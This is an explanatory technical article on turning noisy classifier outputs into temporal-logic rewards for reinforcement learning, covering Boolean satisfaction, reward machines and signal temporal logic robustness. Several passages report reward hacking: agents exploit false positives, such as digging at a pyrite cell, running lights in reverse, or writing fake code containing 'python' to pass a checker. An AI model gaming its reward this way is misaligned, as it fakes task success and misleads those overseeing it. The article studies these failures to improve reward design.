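# Graded and probabilistic temporal logic as reinforcement-learning rewards when the predicates are noisy classifiers

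## How classifier outputs become a temporal-logic reward

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about events in time, such as that something eventually happens, that something else never happens, or that one event follows another. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, a temporal-logic formula can replace a hand-written reward function. The designer writes a formula describing a good episode (one attempt at the task, from start to finish), and a fixed rule computes a numerical reward from the formula and a record of the episode.

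Suppose a warehouse robot must carry boxes to a target location without hitting anything. With numerical rewards, a designer has to decide how many points to give for a delivery, how many to deduct for a collision and when to apply them. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) write the same task in one line, "eventually g and always not o", where g is the target and o is obstacles. This line is useful only if something can determine at each moment whether g and o are true. In a simulator, the program can look this up. In a real warehouse, a learned classifier has to infer it from camera images, and its mistakes become part of the reward.

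### From an image to a reward

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cube into a drawer, and a camera records an image at every step. A predicate is a yes/no statement about a single step, such as "the cube is inside the drawer". The classifier turns each image into a predicate score, a number for that statement at that step. The score may be a probability p, such as 0.8, or a logit, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at even odds. If the predicate concerns something measurable, the score can also be a signed distance, which is positive when the statement holds and negative when it fails.

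The labelling function then maps each step to the set of predicates taken to be true at that step. The simplest version applies a threshold and counts a predicate as true if its probability is above one half. If the drawer is open and the cube is still on the table, the correct label is the set containing only "drawer open". The sequence of labels, or of the scores themselves, is the trace of the episode. A semantics is a rule that assigns a value to a formula and a trace. The agent receives this value as its reward, usually at the end of the episode. The main choices of semantics are Boolean satisfaction, signal temporal logic robustness, fuzzy truth values and the probability of satisfaction.

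Much of the research on such rewards leaves out the classifier. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes access to a function that returns exactly the predicates that are true in each state. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) instead builds the whole pipeline from images. It queries a vision-language model with a plain question about one predicate at a time ("Is the drawer open?"), treats the answers as labels, and trains a small image network on them so that labelling takes little compute during learning.

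The accuracy of those answers varied widely. The model was right 99.6% of the time in a simple grid world with coloured shapes. In rendered scenes of a robot arm, it was right 99.3% of the time for "cube inside drawer", 74.6% for "drawer open" and 59.0% for "window fully open". The last figure is lower than the 63.9% that a program would have scored by always answering "no", because the window was fully open in only 36.1% of the frames.

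High accuracy can mislead too when the event is rare. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through a coffee sensor in an office of 108 grid cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The sensor fires in 99% of the cases where coffee is present and stays silent in 99% of the cases where it is absent. When it fires, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the robot really is at a coffee machine:

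(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

So about one alarm in three is a false positive, meaning the classifier reports that a predicate is true when it is false. A false negative is the opposite mistake. Temporal-logic tasks often depend on rare events, such as an arrival or a collision, so the share of alarms that are false is more informative than overall accuracy.

### The temporal operators

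Formulas combine predicates using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and operators for time. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give the exact meanings for traces that end, as episodes do. Their basic operator is "until" (U). φ U ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j. "The gripper holds the cup until the cup is over the tray" is therefore false if the cup never gets there, and it does not restrict what happens afterwards.

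The other two operators follow from this one. "Eventually φ", written F φ, abbreviates "true U φ" and means that φ holds now or at some later step of the episode. "Always φ", written G φ, abbreviates ¬F ¬φ and means that φ holds at every step from now to the end. A formula is true of an episode if it holds at the first step.

The implication φ → ψ ("if φ, then ψ") is false only when φ is true and ψ is false, so it is equivalent to ¬φ ∨ ψ. It is useful inside an "always" (G). For example, G(red light → F stopped) requires that after every red light the car stops, at that step or later. A car that never meets a red light satisfies the formula without braking. If the classifier misses every red light, the labels also satisfy the formula, whether or not the car stops.

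*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) gives a simulated arm the task F G (d < 0.2), where d is the distance from its tip to the goal, together with a G formula that requires the tip to avoid two obstacles. The formula's value depends on the whole trajectory, so the arm receives it as a reward only at the end of the episode. On a finite trace, F G goal ("eventually always at the goal") is satisfied exactly when the tip is at the goal at the last step. F goal is more lenient because the tip only has to be at the goal for at least one step.

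### What the agent maximises

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected discounted return. This is the average, over the episodes the policy might produce, of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Later rewards count for less when γ is below 1.

For a task with a fixed number of steps, Jothimurugan and colleagues give a simple recipe: pay 1 after the last step if the formula holds, and 0 otherwise. Since the payment always falls at the same step, discounting scales every policy's return by the same factor, and the policy with the best return is also the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. (For tasks with no time limit the match can break down. Some formulas then have no discounted reward that picks out the right policy in every environment.)

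The recipe assumes the labels are correct. If they come from a classifier, the agent maximises the probability that the *labelled* episode satisfies the formula. The reward does not distinguish a policy that does the task from one that produces labels satisfying the formula without doing the task.

That chance is an average over the episodes a policy might produce. The satisfaction probability used as a semantics is instead the probability that the formula is true of one finished episode, given the classifier's outputs.

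### Reward machines

Computing a reward that depends on past events requires memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a delivery task in an office grid. The agent must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any decorations. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the office with coffee and 0 for reaching it without, so its location alone does not determine the reward.

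Their remedy is the reward machine, a finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. It begins in a fixed starting state, and a transition function maps the current state and label to the next state. In its simple form, it also assigns a numerical reward to each pair of state and label. For the coffee task, the machine starts in state u₀ ("no coffee yet") and stays there as long as the label contains neither coffee nor a decoration. A coffee label moves it to u₁ ("carrying coffee"). From u₁, an office label ends the episode with a reward of 1. A decoration label ends the episode from either state, with no reward.

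The reward depends only on the agent's location and the machine's state, so an agent that observes both can learn with standard algorithms.

*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) shows how to translate formulas in temporal logic and other formal languages into reward machines automatically. The formula F goal ∧ G ¬hazard needs only three states: one for "neither goal nor hazard seen", one for "goal seen, no hazard" and one for "hazard seen", which the machine never leaves. The machine can give the reward only at the last step, because the robot may still meet a hazard after reaching the goal.

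Because a reward machine has memory, a wrong label can affect it for many steps. A single false coffee label puts the machine in u₁ when the agent has no coffee, and the machine stays there until it receives an office or decoration label. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that such an error carries over into every later estimate of the machine's state.

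### Three kinds of classifier error

The harm a wrong label does depends partly on the source of the error. Some errors are independent from step to step. Electrical noise in a sensor is nearly so, as are the coffee sensor's errors above if each reading has its own fixed error rate regardless of the previous reading. Such errors tend to average out over more observations because each one adds new evidence.

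Other errors repeat, because whatever made the classifier mislabel an object once is still there when it labels that object again. In a toy problem from Li and colleagues, a robot has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot. One cell contains iron pyrite, but the robot's model gives it a 0.6 probability of being gold. With a threshold of one half, that cell is labelled "gold" every time the robot digs there, so ten digs provide no more information than one. Video processing can also repeat errors. In the robot scenes, Parac and Ardon showed the vision-language model only every tenth frame and interpolated the labels in between, so one wrong answer can spread to the frames around it.

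The remaining kind of error becomes more frequent during training because it is rewarded. If a certain pose of the arm triggers a false positive, the agent learns to adopt that pose more often. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot on a nut-assembly task with a vision-language model's success predictions as its only reward. The model often predicted success too early, for example while the arm was still picking up the object. Across five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the robot never completed the task.

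*SOLE-R1* (2026) reports the same pattern when general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Gemini, supply the reward. Most failures came from behaviour that raised the predicted progress without solving the task. One recurring mistake was giving middling scores to scenes that only looked right, with an object near its target or lined up with it.

Both experiments used a single model's output for the whole task, without a temporal-logic formula. They are good evidence that agents find a classifier's false positives, but they did not test how those false positives affect a reward computed from a formula.

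An agent can learn to exploit errors in its estimate of task progress even when the training reward is correct. Li and colleagues rewarded their agents according to the true labels and used noisy labels only for the agents' own estimates of progress. The gold-digging robot that relied on thresholded labels still often dug at the nearby pyrite cell and went straight to the depot. In a driving task, an agent with a forward-facing camera often ran the red light in reverse, when it could not see the colour. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) describes how naive agents similarly tend to exploit errors in their own model, which leads to task failure and unsafe behaviour.

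Independent and repeated errors test whether a semantics tolerates noise, measured by how far the reward strays from its true value over whatever episodes happen to occur. Errors that the agent seeks out test whether it can exploit the semantics, and the relevant measure is the highest reward it can get without doing the task. Accuracy on a fixed set of images helps in assessing tolerance but is much less useful for assessing exploitation, because a learning agent changes which images the classifier receives.

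### A five-step running example

Suppose a wheeled robot has five steps to reach a goal while staying out of a hazard. The formula is F goal ∧ G ¬hazard, which has the same form as the one for the warehouse task. At each step a classifier gives one probability that the robot is at the goal and another that it is in the hazard.

| Predicate score | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
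| goal, first version | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| goal, second version | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| hazard, both versions | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The robot never actually reaches the goal. The 0.60 at step 4 is a false positive, which a camera might produce when the robot passes close to the goal at an awkward angle. In the second version of the episode, the classifier is slightly less confident at step 4 and gives a score of 0.45, while the other nine scores stay the same. With a threshold of 0.5, the goal counts as reached at step 4 in the first version but not in the second.

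## Boolean satisfaction and the effect of one wrong label

Under Boolean satisfaction, the first version of the running example earns a reward of 1, although the robot never reached the goal. The goal score at step 4 is 0.60, the only one of the ten scores above the threshold, so F goal is true. No step is labeled as a hazard, so G ¬hazard is also true. In the second version, the goal score at step 4 is 0.45, so F goal is false and the reward is correctly 0.

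A change of 0.15 in one score therefore moves the reward across its whole range. Most changes of that size have no effect on the reward. For example, it would still be 1 if the goal score at step 4 rose from 0.60 to 0.75, or if the hazard score at that step rose from 0.20 to 0.35. An error in a score changes the label only if it moves the score across the threshold, in which case the label flips completely.

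### How the chance of a false verdict grows

Suppose the robot never reaches the goal in an episode of T steps, and at each step the classifier wrongly reports the goal with probability e, independently of the other steps. All T labels are correct with probability (1 − e)^T. Since F goal needs only one true label, the chance of a false success is

1 − (1 − e)^T

A single wrong label can also change the result for "always". If the robot stays out of the hazard throughout, one false hazard label at any step makes G ¬hazard false, so the same expression gives the chance of a false violation. With e = 0.01 and T = 100, that chance is 63%, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time at each step.

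| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Keeping the chance of a false verdict under 5% over 100 steps would take an error rate of about 0.05%, or one wrong label in 2,000.

The opposite mistakes are much less likely if the event lasts. When the robot stays at the goal for k steps, F goal evaluates to false only if the classifier misses all k. With a 30% chance of a miss at each step, the chance of missing all five steps of a five-step stay is about 0.2%. A long stay in the hazard is just as hard to miss, but if a collision lasts only one step, a single false negative makes the episode look safe.

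For some formulas, the chance of a wrong verdict does not grow with episode length. The verdict on F G goal, for example, depends only on the last label, so it is wrong with probability e. But if that label is wrong, no other label can correct the verdict.

Errors in the two halves of the running example's formula combine. Suppose a run has 100 steps and each predicate has a 1% error rate, with all errors independent. A robot that visits the goal for one step and avoids the hazard gets the reward only 36% of the time, mostly because of false hazard labels. A robot that avoids the hazard but never goes near the goal gets it 23% of the time. The robot that does the task still gets the reward more often, but the gap is 13 percentage points, compared with 100 if the labels had no errors.

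An agent that can influence how long the episode lasts can also exploit independent errors. If an episode ends only at a reported success or a time limit, a robot with the task F goal can wait for a false positive. With G ¬hazard, the robot instead has an incentive to end the episode early, because that leaves fewer chances for a false alarm.

### Why a reward machine makes some errors permanent

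A reward machine keeps no record of earlier labels, so it cannot use new labels to correct an old one. In the machine for F goal ∧ G ¬hazard, a false hazard label at step 2 moves the machine to the "hazard seen" state, which has no exit. The reward is then 0 even if the remaining 98 labels are all correct. A false goal label moves the machine to "goal seen, no hazard", which it can leave only on a hazard label.

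A missed goal does less harm. The machine stays where it was, and the robot can wait at the goal or come back to it until a correct label arrives. (If the classifier misses the goal every time from that angle, waiting does not help.)

Other machines can recover from a wrong label. For G(red light → F stopped), a false red-light label moves the machine into a state where a stop is required, and the next "stopped" label returns it to its previous state. In the coffee task, an agent whose machine has wrongly moved to "carrying coffee" could still fetch the coffee, which would make the machine's state correct again. But if the reward also comes from the machine, the agent has no reason to fetch it, because going straight to the office earns the same reward sooner.

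Splitting a task into ordered subgoals offers some protection, because a wholly false success then requires several false positives. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, an idle agent has a 63% chance of passing one subgoal, 26% for two in sequence and 8% for three. A learning agent can raise its chances by completing the easy subgoals and relying on a false positive for the hard one.

Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, measured how wrong labels affect agents that have already learned their task. They trained ten agents in each of two grid worlds, using hand-made reward machines and perfect labels, until every agent succeeded every time. Then, at each step, they corrupted the label with a fixed probability by replacing one event with a randomly chosen event, or deleting it if the random choice was the same event. They tested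 each agent at each noise level without retraining it.

In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button that makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, then has to find and eat the cookie. In SymbolWorld, a symbol and sometimes an arrow in the first room show which object to collect and on which side.

| Labels altered | CookieWorld success | SymbolWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
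| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

These losses are far smaller than 1 − (1 − e)^T. A successful CookieWorld episode takes about 36 steps, so at 1% noise up to 30% of episodes should contain at least one altered label, yet fewer than 2% failed. In most cases, the altered label did not trigger a harmful transition, or the agent recovered. The formula gives the chance of a false verdict when any single error changes the verdict, as it does for a bare "eventually" or "always". For a larger machine, it is closer to an upper limit.

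In all of the few failures in SymbolWorld, the agent collected the wrong object. Nodari and Cerutti explain how one wrong label can cause this. If noise changes the symbol in the first label that shows the instruction, the machine moves to the state for a different task, and the agent then pursues the wrong object even if every later label is correct. SymbolWorld's success rate is high partly because random noise rarely changes that label, and noise aimed at it would cause far more failures.

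This experiment does not alter training, so it measures how agents lose track of a task they have learned, not what they learn from a corrupted reward. Parac and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect on learning with a baseline method that treats noisy labels as correct. It performed well on the coffee task with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones. On a task of visiting four locations in order, it failed to converge, although only the sensor for the first location was noisy. The baseline also had to learn the reward machine from the noisy labels, so its failure reflects both errors in the machine and errors in tracking its state.

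### Learning from a noisy verdict of 0 or 1

More direct evidence on training comes from language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers a question, and a program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This resembles Boolean satisfaction reduced to its final verdict. The two main studies below, from January and March 2026, contain no temporal formula, but they are relevant to what happens after a formula has produced a wrong verdict.

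Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a checker that accepts wrong answers at one fixed rate and rejects correct answers at another. Their central quantity is

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

A perfect checker has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. The training algorithm in their analysis samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A correct answer earns J more than a wrong one on average, so J sets the direction of learning. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, the simplest form of their result is

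dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive. Wrong answers therefore die out when J is above zero and take over when it is below zero. Noise that leaves J positive slows learning without changing where it ends up.

They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly flipping the checker's verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

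| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. Training stopped after two passes through the data, while the noisy runs were still behind, so the prediction that they eventually catch up is untested here.

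The same quantity can describe a formula's verdict. Take F goal with independent errors at rate e, and compare a robot that spends one step at the goal with one that never gets there. The difference in their chances of a reward is

J = (1 − 2e)(1 − e)^(T − 1)

With e = 0.01, J is 0.36 for 100 steps and 0.0065 for 500. J stays positive for any e below one half, so on this analysis longer episodes would slow learning but never reverse it, though the slowdown can be prohibitive. Rad and colleagues estimate that training time grows roughly as 1/J, which at 500 steps would mean about 150 times as long. Applying this analysis to robot episodes extrapolates from single answers, and it holds only if every failed episode has the same chance of a false success.

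That last condition is the weak point. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky (2026)* notes that studies finding this kind of training robust have modelled the checker's errors as random corruption. In a real test suite, the paper notes, errors persist for particular tasks, so a learner can find the same error again.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into a checker for arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in one format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format. False positives with a fixed trigger had worse effects. When the checker also accepted answers close to the right number, nearly every wrong answer was earning a reward by about step 50, and progress stalled. When it accepted any output containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation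 code followed by an arbitrary number. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) give this model's final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

The false-positive rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. A trigger that is rare at first can still ruin training if the model can learn to produce it. For the same reason, J measured at the start is a poor predictor of its value a thousand steps later.

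Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a case in which the learner does not even have to search. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose answer keys were wrong answers the same model had generated earlier. An existing data set of this kind contained many correct answers, so they first removed 16.4% of it, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

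The model earned an average reward 149% higher on the wrong answer keys than on the correct ones. After training on the wrong keys, its accuracy on three sets of competition problems was 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower than after training on the correct keys. Zhu and Kang attribute the high reward to the wrong answers being ones the model already tended to give, which made them easier to match than the right answers. When the wrong keys were random, so that the model had no tendency to match them, accuracy instead fell below that of the untrained model.

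With half the answer keys wrong, they also tried five algorithms meant to make training more stable or less sensitive to noise. None consistently recovered the lost accuracy, including one that was given the true noise rate and adjusted the rewards for it. That correction assumes that errors do not depend on the question, but a wrong answer key accepts the same wrong answer to its question every time.

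For a robot, the comparable error would be a false "at the goal" label at a spot that its untrained policy already visits often. The reward would then rise quickly from the start of training, which would look like success. None of these experiments tests that case with a temporal formula, but the mechanism does not depend on language. Gupta and Joshi take a similar view of why studies seem to disagree about whether noise is tolerable or destructive. They attribute the tolerant results to random flips and the destructive ones to wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes.

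### The case for a cut-off

An advantage of thresholding over grading is that it removes small errors in the scores. In the first version of the running example, the robot is never at the goal or in the hazard, yet all ten scores are above zero, so all ten are slightly wrong. The threshold turns nine of them into correct labels. In the second version it corrects all ten, whereas a graded reward equal to the highest goal score would give a reward of 0.45 for a failed episode. An agent could collect that reward repeatedly by passing close to the goal. With the threshold, it receives nothing until a score crosses the threshold.

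This protects best against middling scores for scenes that only look right, which were a common failure when general-purpose models supplied the reward. It does not protect against a confident false positive, and it enlarges the error when a wrong score falls just above the threshold, as with the pyrite cell.

The derivation above suggests using different thresholds for different predicates. For F goal, a high threshold does little harm if the robot can stay at the goal for several steps, because only one of those steps has to pass. For G ¬hazard, a high threshold on the hazard score prevents false alarms but misses brief collisions. A threshold can also be too high to work at all. In a test by Parac and colleagues, 0.7 worked, but 0.9 rejected every event.

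Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested a reward with a cut-off on agents that learn from a vision-language model. The model scores how similar the agent's recent behaviour is to a written instruction, and this score serves as an extra reward. In three game environments, agents trained with two such reward models scored on average 49% and 41% below an agent that received a bonus for novel observations instead. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the task was to fetch a key, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

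Some of the false positives occurred because the similarity score ignored order. It stayed high when the researchers swapped two parts of a behaviour or cut one of them off, so picking up a tool could earn a reward for "pick up a tool, then fix a machine". A reward machine keeps track of the order, so the classifier has to recognise only one event at a time.

To compare the two kinds of error, they replaced the model with a program with access to the correct subgoals. One variant left out some of the rewards for reaching them. The other gave every correct reward but added a one-time reward of 0.1 at various wrong places on the map. The false rewards reduced performance more than the missing ones did. The comparison is informative but inexact, because removing a full reward at a subgoal and adding a small one elsewhere are not errors of equal size.

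The proposed reward, BiMI, sets a threshold that a chosen share of correct examples, such as 90%, would pass. Behaviour that passes earns a one-time reward of 1 for that instruction, minus the frequency with which the instruction has recently appeared to be fulfilled. This deduction shrinks rewards that occur suspiciously often. Because the threshold is set using only correct examples, it directly limits false negatives, while the false positive rate depends on how high wrong behaviour scores.

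Without the deduction, the binary reward raised scores for the two reward models by 151% and 53% in the navigation environment Minigrid and by 14% and 3% in the survival game Crafter, but barely changed them in *Montezuma's Revenge* (−3.5% and +0.6%). Adding the deduction improved scores in Minigrid and *Montezuma's Revenge* but lowered Crafter scores below their starting level.

These gains are limited evidence for thresholds because BiMI made three changes at once, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The earlier rewards already had a cut-off, but above it they gave a graded amount repeatedly, up to a cap. BiMI fixed the amount at 1, gave it only once, and set the threshold from data. Giving the reward only once may account for much of the gains, since it stops an agent from collecting the same false reward at every step. A reward machine for "eventually" already gives its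 reward only once.

Later work on language models supports part of the claim about false positives. Rad and colleagues found that accepting 70% of wrong answers did more harm than rejecting 70% of correct ones, and Egashira and colleagues saw training collapse only with false positives. Gupta and Joshi note, however, that learning in the same experiments also plateaued when false negatives covered a whole domain. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough (2026)* varied both error rates on programming tasks and found little difference between their effects. The best reward during training was 0.878 with half of the wrong answers accepted and 5% of the correct ones rejected, and 0.896 with the rates swapped. Each setting ran with a single random seed, and the paper concludes that such differences do not establish that one kind of error is generally preferable. None of these studies repeats the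 vision-language experiment. The evidence that false positives are worse is strongest where the learner can produce them at will, and whether they are worse when errors are random is still an open question.

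## Signal temporal logic robustness as a reward

Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the distance between each score and the cut-off, which a threshold discards. Its predicates compare a measured quantity with a limit, such as "the distance to the goal is below 0.2 metres", and its temporal operators can carry time bounds, so that "eventually" can mean "within 20 seconds". Every formula also has a robustness, a number that is positive when the episode satisfies the formula and negative when the episode violates it. The size of the number measures the margin.

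In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Jones, Aksaray and colleagues trained agents to maximise this robustness value. They credit the measure to Fainekos and Pappas (2009) and Donzé and Maler (2010).

The definition starts from the predicates and works outwards. Each predicate has a margin at each step, which is positive when the predicate is true and negative when it is false. For "the distance is below 0.2", the margin is 0.2 minus the distance. The remaining rules, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, give in recursive form, combine these margins:

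| Formula | Robustness at step i |
|---|---|
| not φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two |
| F φ | the largest value of φ from step i onwards |
| G φ | the smallest value of φ from step i onwards |
| φ U ψ | the largest value, over all steps j ≥ i, of min(ψ at j, lowest φ from i up to but not including j) |

The smallest of several numbers is positive exactly when all of them are, and the largest is positive exactly when at least one is. The sign therefore follows the Boolean rules at every level of the formula, a property called soundness. Only zero is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues count zero as a failure, whereas Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, count it as a success.

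In the running example, let the margin be the score minus 0.5. The margin for "not in the hazard" is then the negative of the hazard margin.

| Margin | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal, first version | −0.45 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 | largest: 0.10 |
| goal, second version | −0.45 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.05 | −0.30 | largest: −0.05 |
| not hazard, both versions | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.40 | smallest: 0.30 |

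The "and" in F goal ∧ G ¬hazard takes the smaller of the two results, so the robustness is 0.10 in the first version and −0.05 in the second. A change of 0.15 in one score changes this reward by 0.15, whereas it changed the Boolean reward by 1. But the sign flips at the same point as the Boolean verdict, so using only the sign gives the same false success as using a threshold.

The incentive to pass close to the goal also remains. In the second version, the near pass receives 0.40 more reward than an episode whose goal score never rises above 0.05.

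### Why errors do not grow

Suppose every margin in an episode is within d of its true value. The robustness is then within d of its true value too. To see why, let x₁, …, xₙ be the computed numbers that go into a maximum and y₁, …, yₙ the true ones. For every i,

xᵢ ≤ yᵢ + d ≤ max(y) + d

so max(x) ≤ max(y) + d. Swapping x and y gives the same inequality in the other direction, which means the two maxima differ by at most d. The same holds for a minimum, because min(x) = −max(−x). "Not" changes the sign of an error but not its size. Every formula combines its margins using only these three operations, so applying the argument at each level, from the predicates outwards, proves the claim.

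The bound does not depend on the length of the episode, the number of predicates or the depth of the formula. It can also certify that an episode satisfies the formula. If a range finder is accurate to 2 cm and the computed robustness is 5 cm, the true robustness is at least 3 cm, so the episode satisfies the formula.

The running example shows that a classifier error can change the robustness by its full amount. A perfect classifier would have scored the goal 0 at every step, and the robustness would have been −0.5. The computed robustness is 0.10, which is too high by 0.60, the same as the error in the goal score at step 4.

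The certificate improves on a simple threshold only when the true margin can take intermediate values, as a distance can. When a classifier detects a yes/no fact, the true score is 0 or 1. If d is below 0.5, every score is on the correct side of the threshold, so Boolean satisfaction also gives the right verdict. If d is 0.5 or more, the bound cannot rule out a wrong sign.

### Noise and the most extreme step

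The bound requires the largest error in the episode rather than a typical one. The first simulated arm task in Li and colleagues (2016) has 200 steps and three distances, so d would have to cover 600 readings. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, a single reading is within 0.3 of the truth 99.7% of the time, but 100 readings are all that accurate only 76% of the time. A neural network usually has no known largest error, although conformal methods can estimate a bound that holds with a chosen probability.

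Random noise also biases the result, even if it averages to zero at each step. A maximum picks out the step where the noise happened to be most favourable, and a minimum picks out the least favourable one. If the true margin is constant and the noise is independent from step to step with standard deviation 0.1, the expected maximum exceeds the true value by these amounts:

| Steps | Upward bias of "eventually" |
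|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 0.30 |

"Always" has a downward bias of the same size. The bias grows slowly with the number of steps T and never exceeds σ√(2 ln T), where σ is the standard deviation.

The bias affects learning because it is larger for policies that fail than for those that succeed. For example, a robot that stays away from the goal, with a true margin of −0.2 at all 100 steps, has an expected robustness of about +0.05 for F goal and gets a positive value in 90% of episodes. A second robot spends one step at the goal with a true margin of +0.2 and is otherwise like the first. Its expected robustness is about 0.20, almost the true value, because the real peak is usually also the highest reading. Noise therefore reduces the difference between success and failure from 0.40 to about 0.15.

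Boolean satisfaction would give the same 90%, so grading the reward has not made false successes any rarer. Noise pushes a margin of −0.2 above zero 2.3% of the time, and at that error rate the chance of at least one false label in 100 steps is 90%.

Episode length affects the reward here, as it did with Boolean satisfaction. An idle robot that can stretch an episode from 10 steps to 100 gains about 0.10 in expected reward. F G goal has no such bias because its robustness, like its Boolean verdict, depends only on the last step, and the noise in that reading averages to zero over episodes.

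These figures describe noise that the agent does not influence. An agent that seeks out high errors can do much better than the average.

### Logits, distances and units

Kapoor and colleagues describe robustness as roughly the signed distance by which a signal can change before the verdict changes. This description fits naturally when the margin is a distance. A classifier's logit has the right sign, but its size measures the network's confidence. A logit of 5 for "the cup is held" does not measure how far the cup would have to slip before the statement became false.

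Logits also change the scale of the reward. In the running example, replacing margins with logits gives a robustness of 0.41 in the first version and −0.20 in the second. The same step determines the value, but the gap between the versions is now 0.61. Logits stretch differences much more near certainty. Moving from a probability of 0.99 to 0.9999 adds 0.01 to the margin but 4.6 to the logit, so a tiny error in probability can make d very large.

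Using logits instead of margins as the reward can change which policy is best. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and one policy reaches a highest goal score of 0.9 in every episode. Another reaches 0.999 in half of its episodes but only 0.4 in the rest, so it fails the threshold half the time. The first policy has the higher average margin (0.40 versus 0.20), but the second has the higher average logit (3.3 versus 2.2).

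True distances carry a similar risk, because a few large successes can offset frequent failures in the average. For this reason, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) does not maximise expected robustness.

A further difficulty arises when predicates have different units. Kapoor and colleagues balanced a pole on a cart using a formula that keeps the cart within 0.1 of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. "And" takes the smaller margin, so the robustness can never exceed 0.1, however upright the pole is. If the angle is in degrees and the cart is at the centre, the angle affects the value only once it passes 11.9 degrees. In radians, it starts to matter at about 6.3 degrees. The two versions of the reward agree on which episodes succeed, but they reward different behaviour along the way. (The controller did balance the pole for the full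 200 steps in repeated runs. It used a neural network to predict the cart's motion, but computed the predicates exactly from the predicted state.)

Li and colleagues warn that if one part of a formula changes on a different scale from the others, the agent may optimize only that part. They rescaled their robot's gripper readings by hand to match the other predicates. Where error bounds are known, dividing each margin by its own largest error gives every predicate a d of 1, and a robustness above 1 then certifies success. Probabilities from two classifiers have no units, but they are comparable only if a score of 0.8 means the same thing for both.

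### From an episode value to a trainable reward

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a sum of rewards that each depend on the current state and action, but robustness is a maximum or minimum over the whole episode. The simplest solution is to give it as a single reward at the end of the episode, as Li and colleagues did. Their algorithm ran a batch of episodes, gave each a weight that grew exponentially with its robustness, and moved the policy towards the actions in the heavily weighted episodes. Every action in an episode gets the same weight, so it takes many episodes to find out which actions mattered.

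A designer can also pay something at every step. One option is to compute the robustness as if the episode had ended at that step and pay that value. Another is to pay only the change since the previous step. In the first version of the running example, the payments are:

| Payment | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
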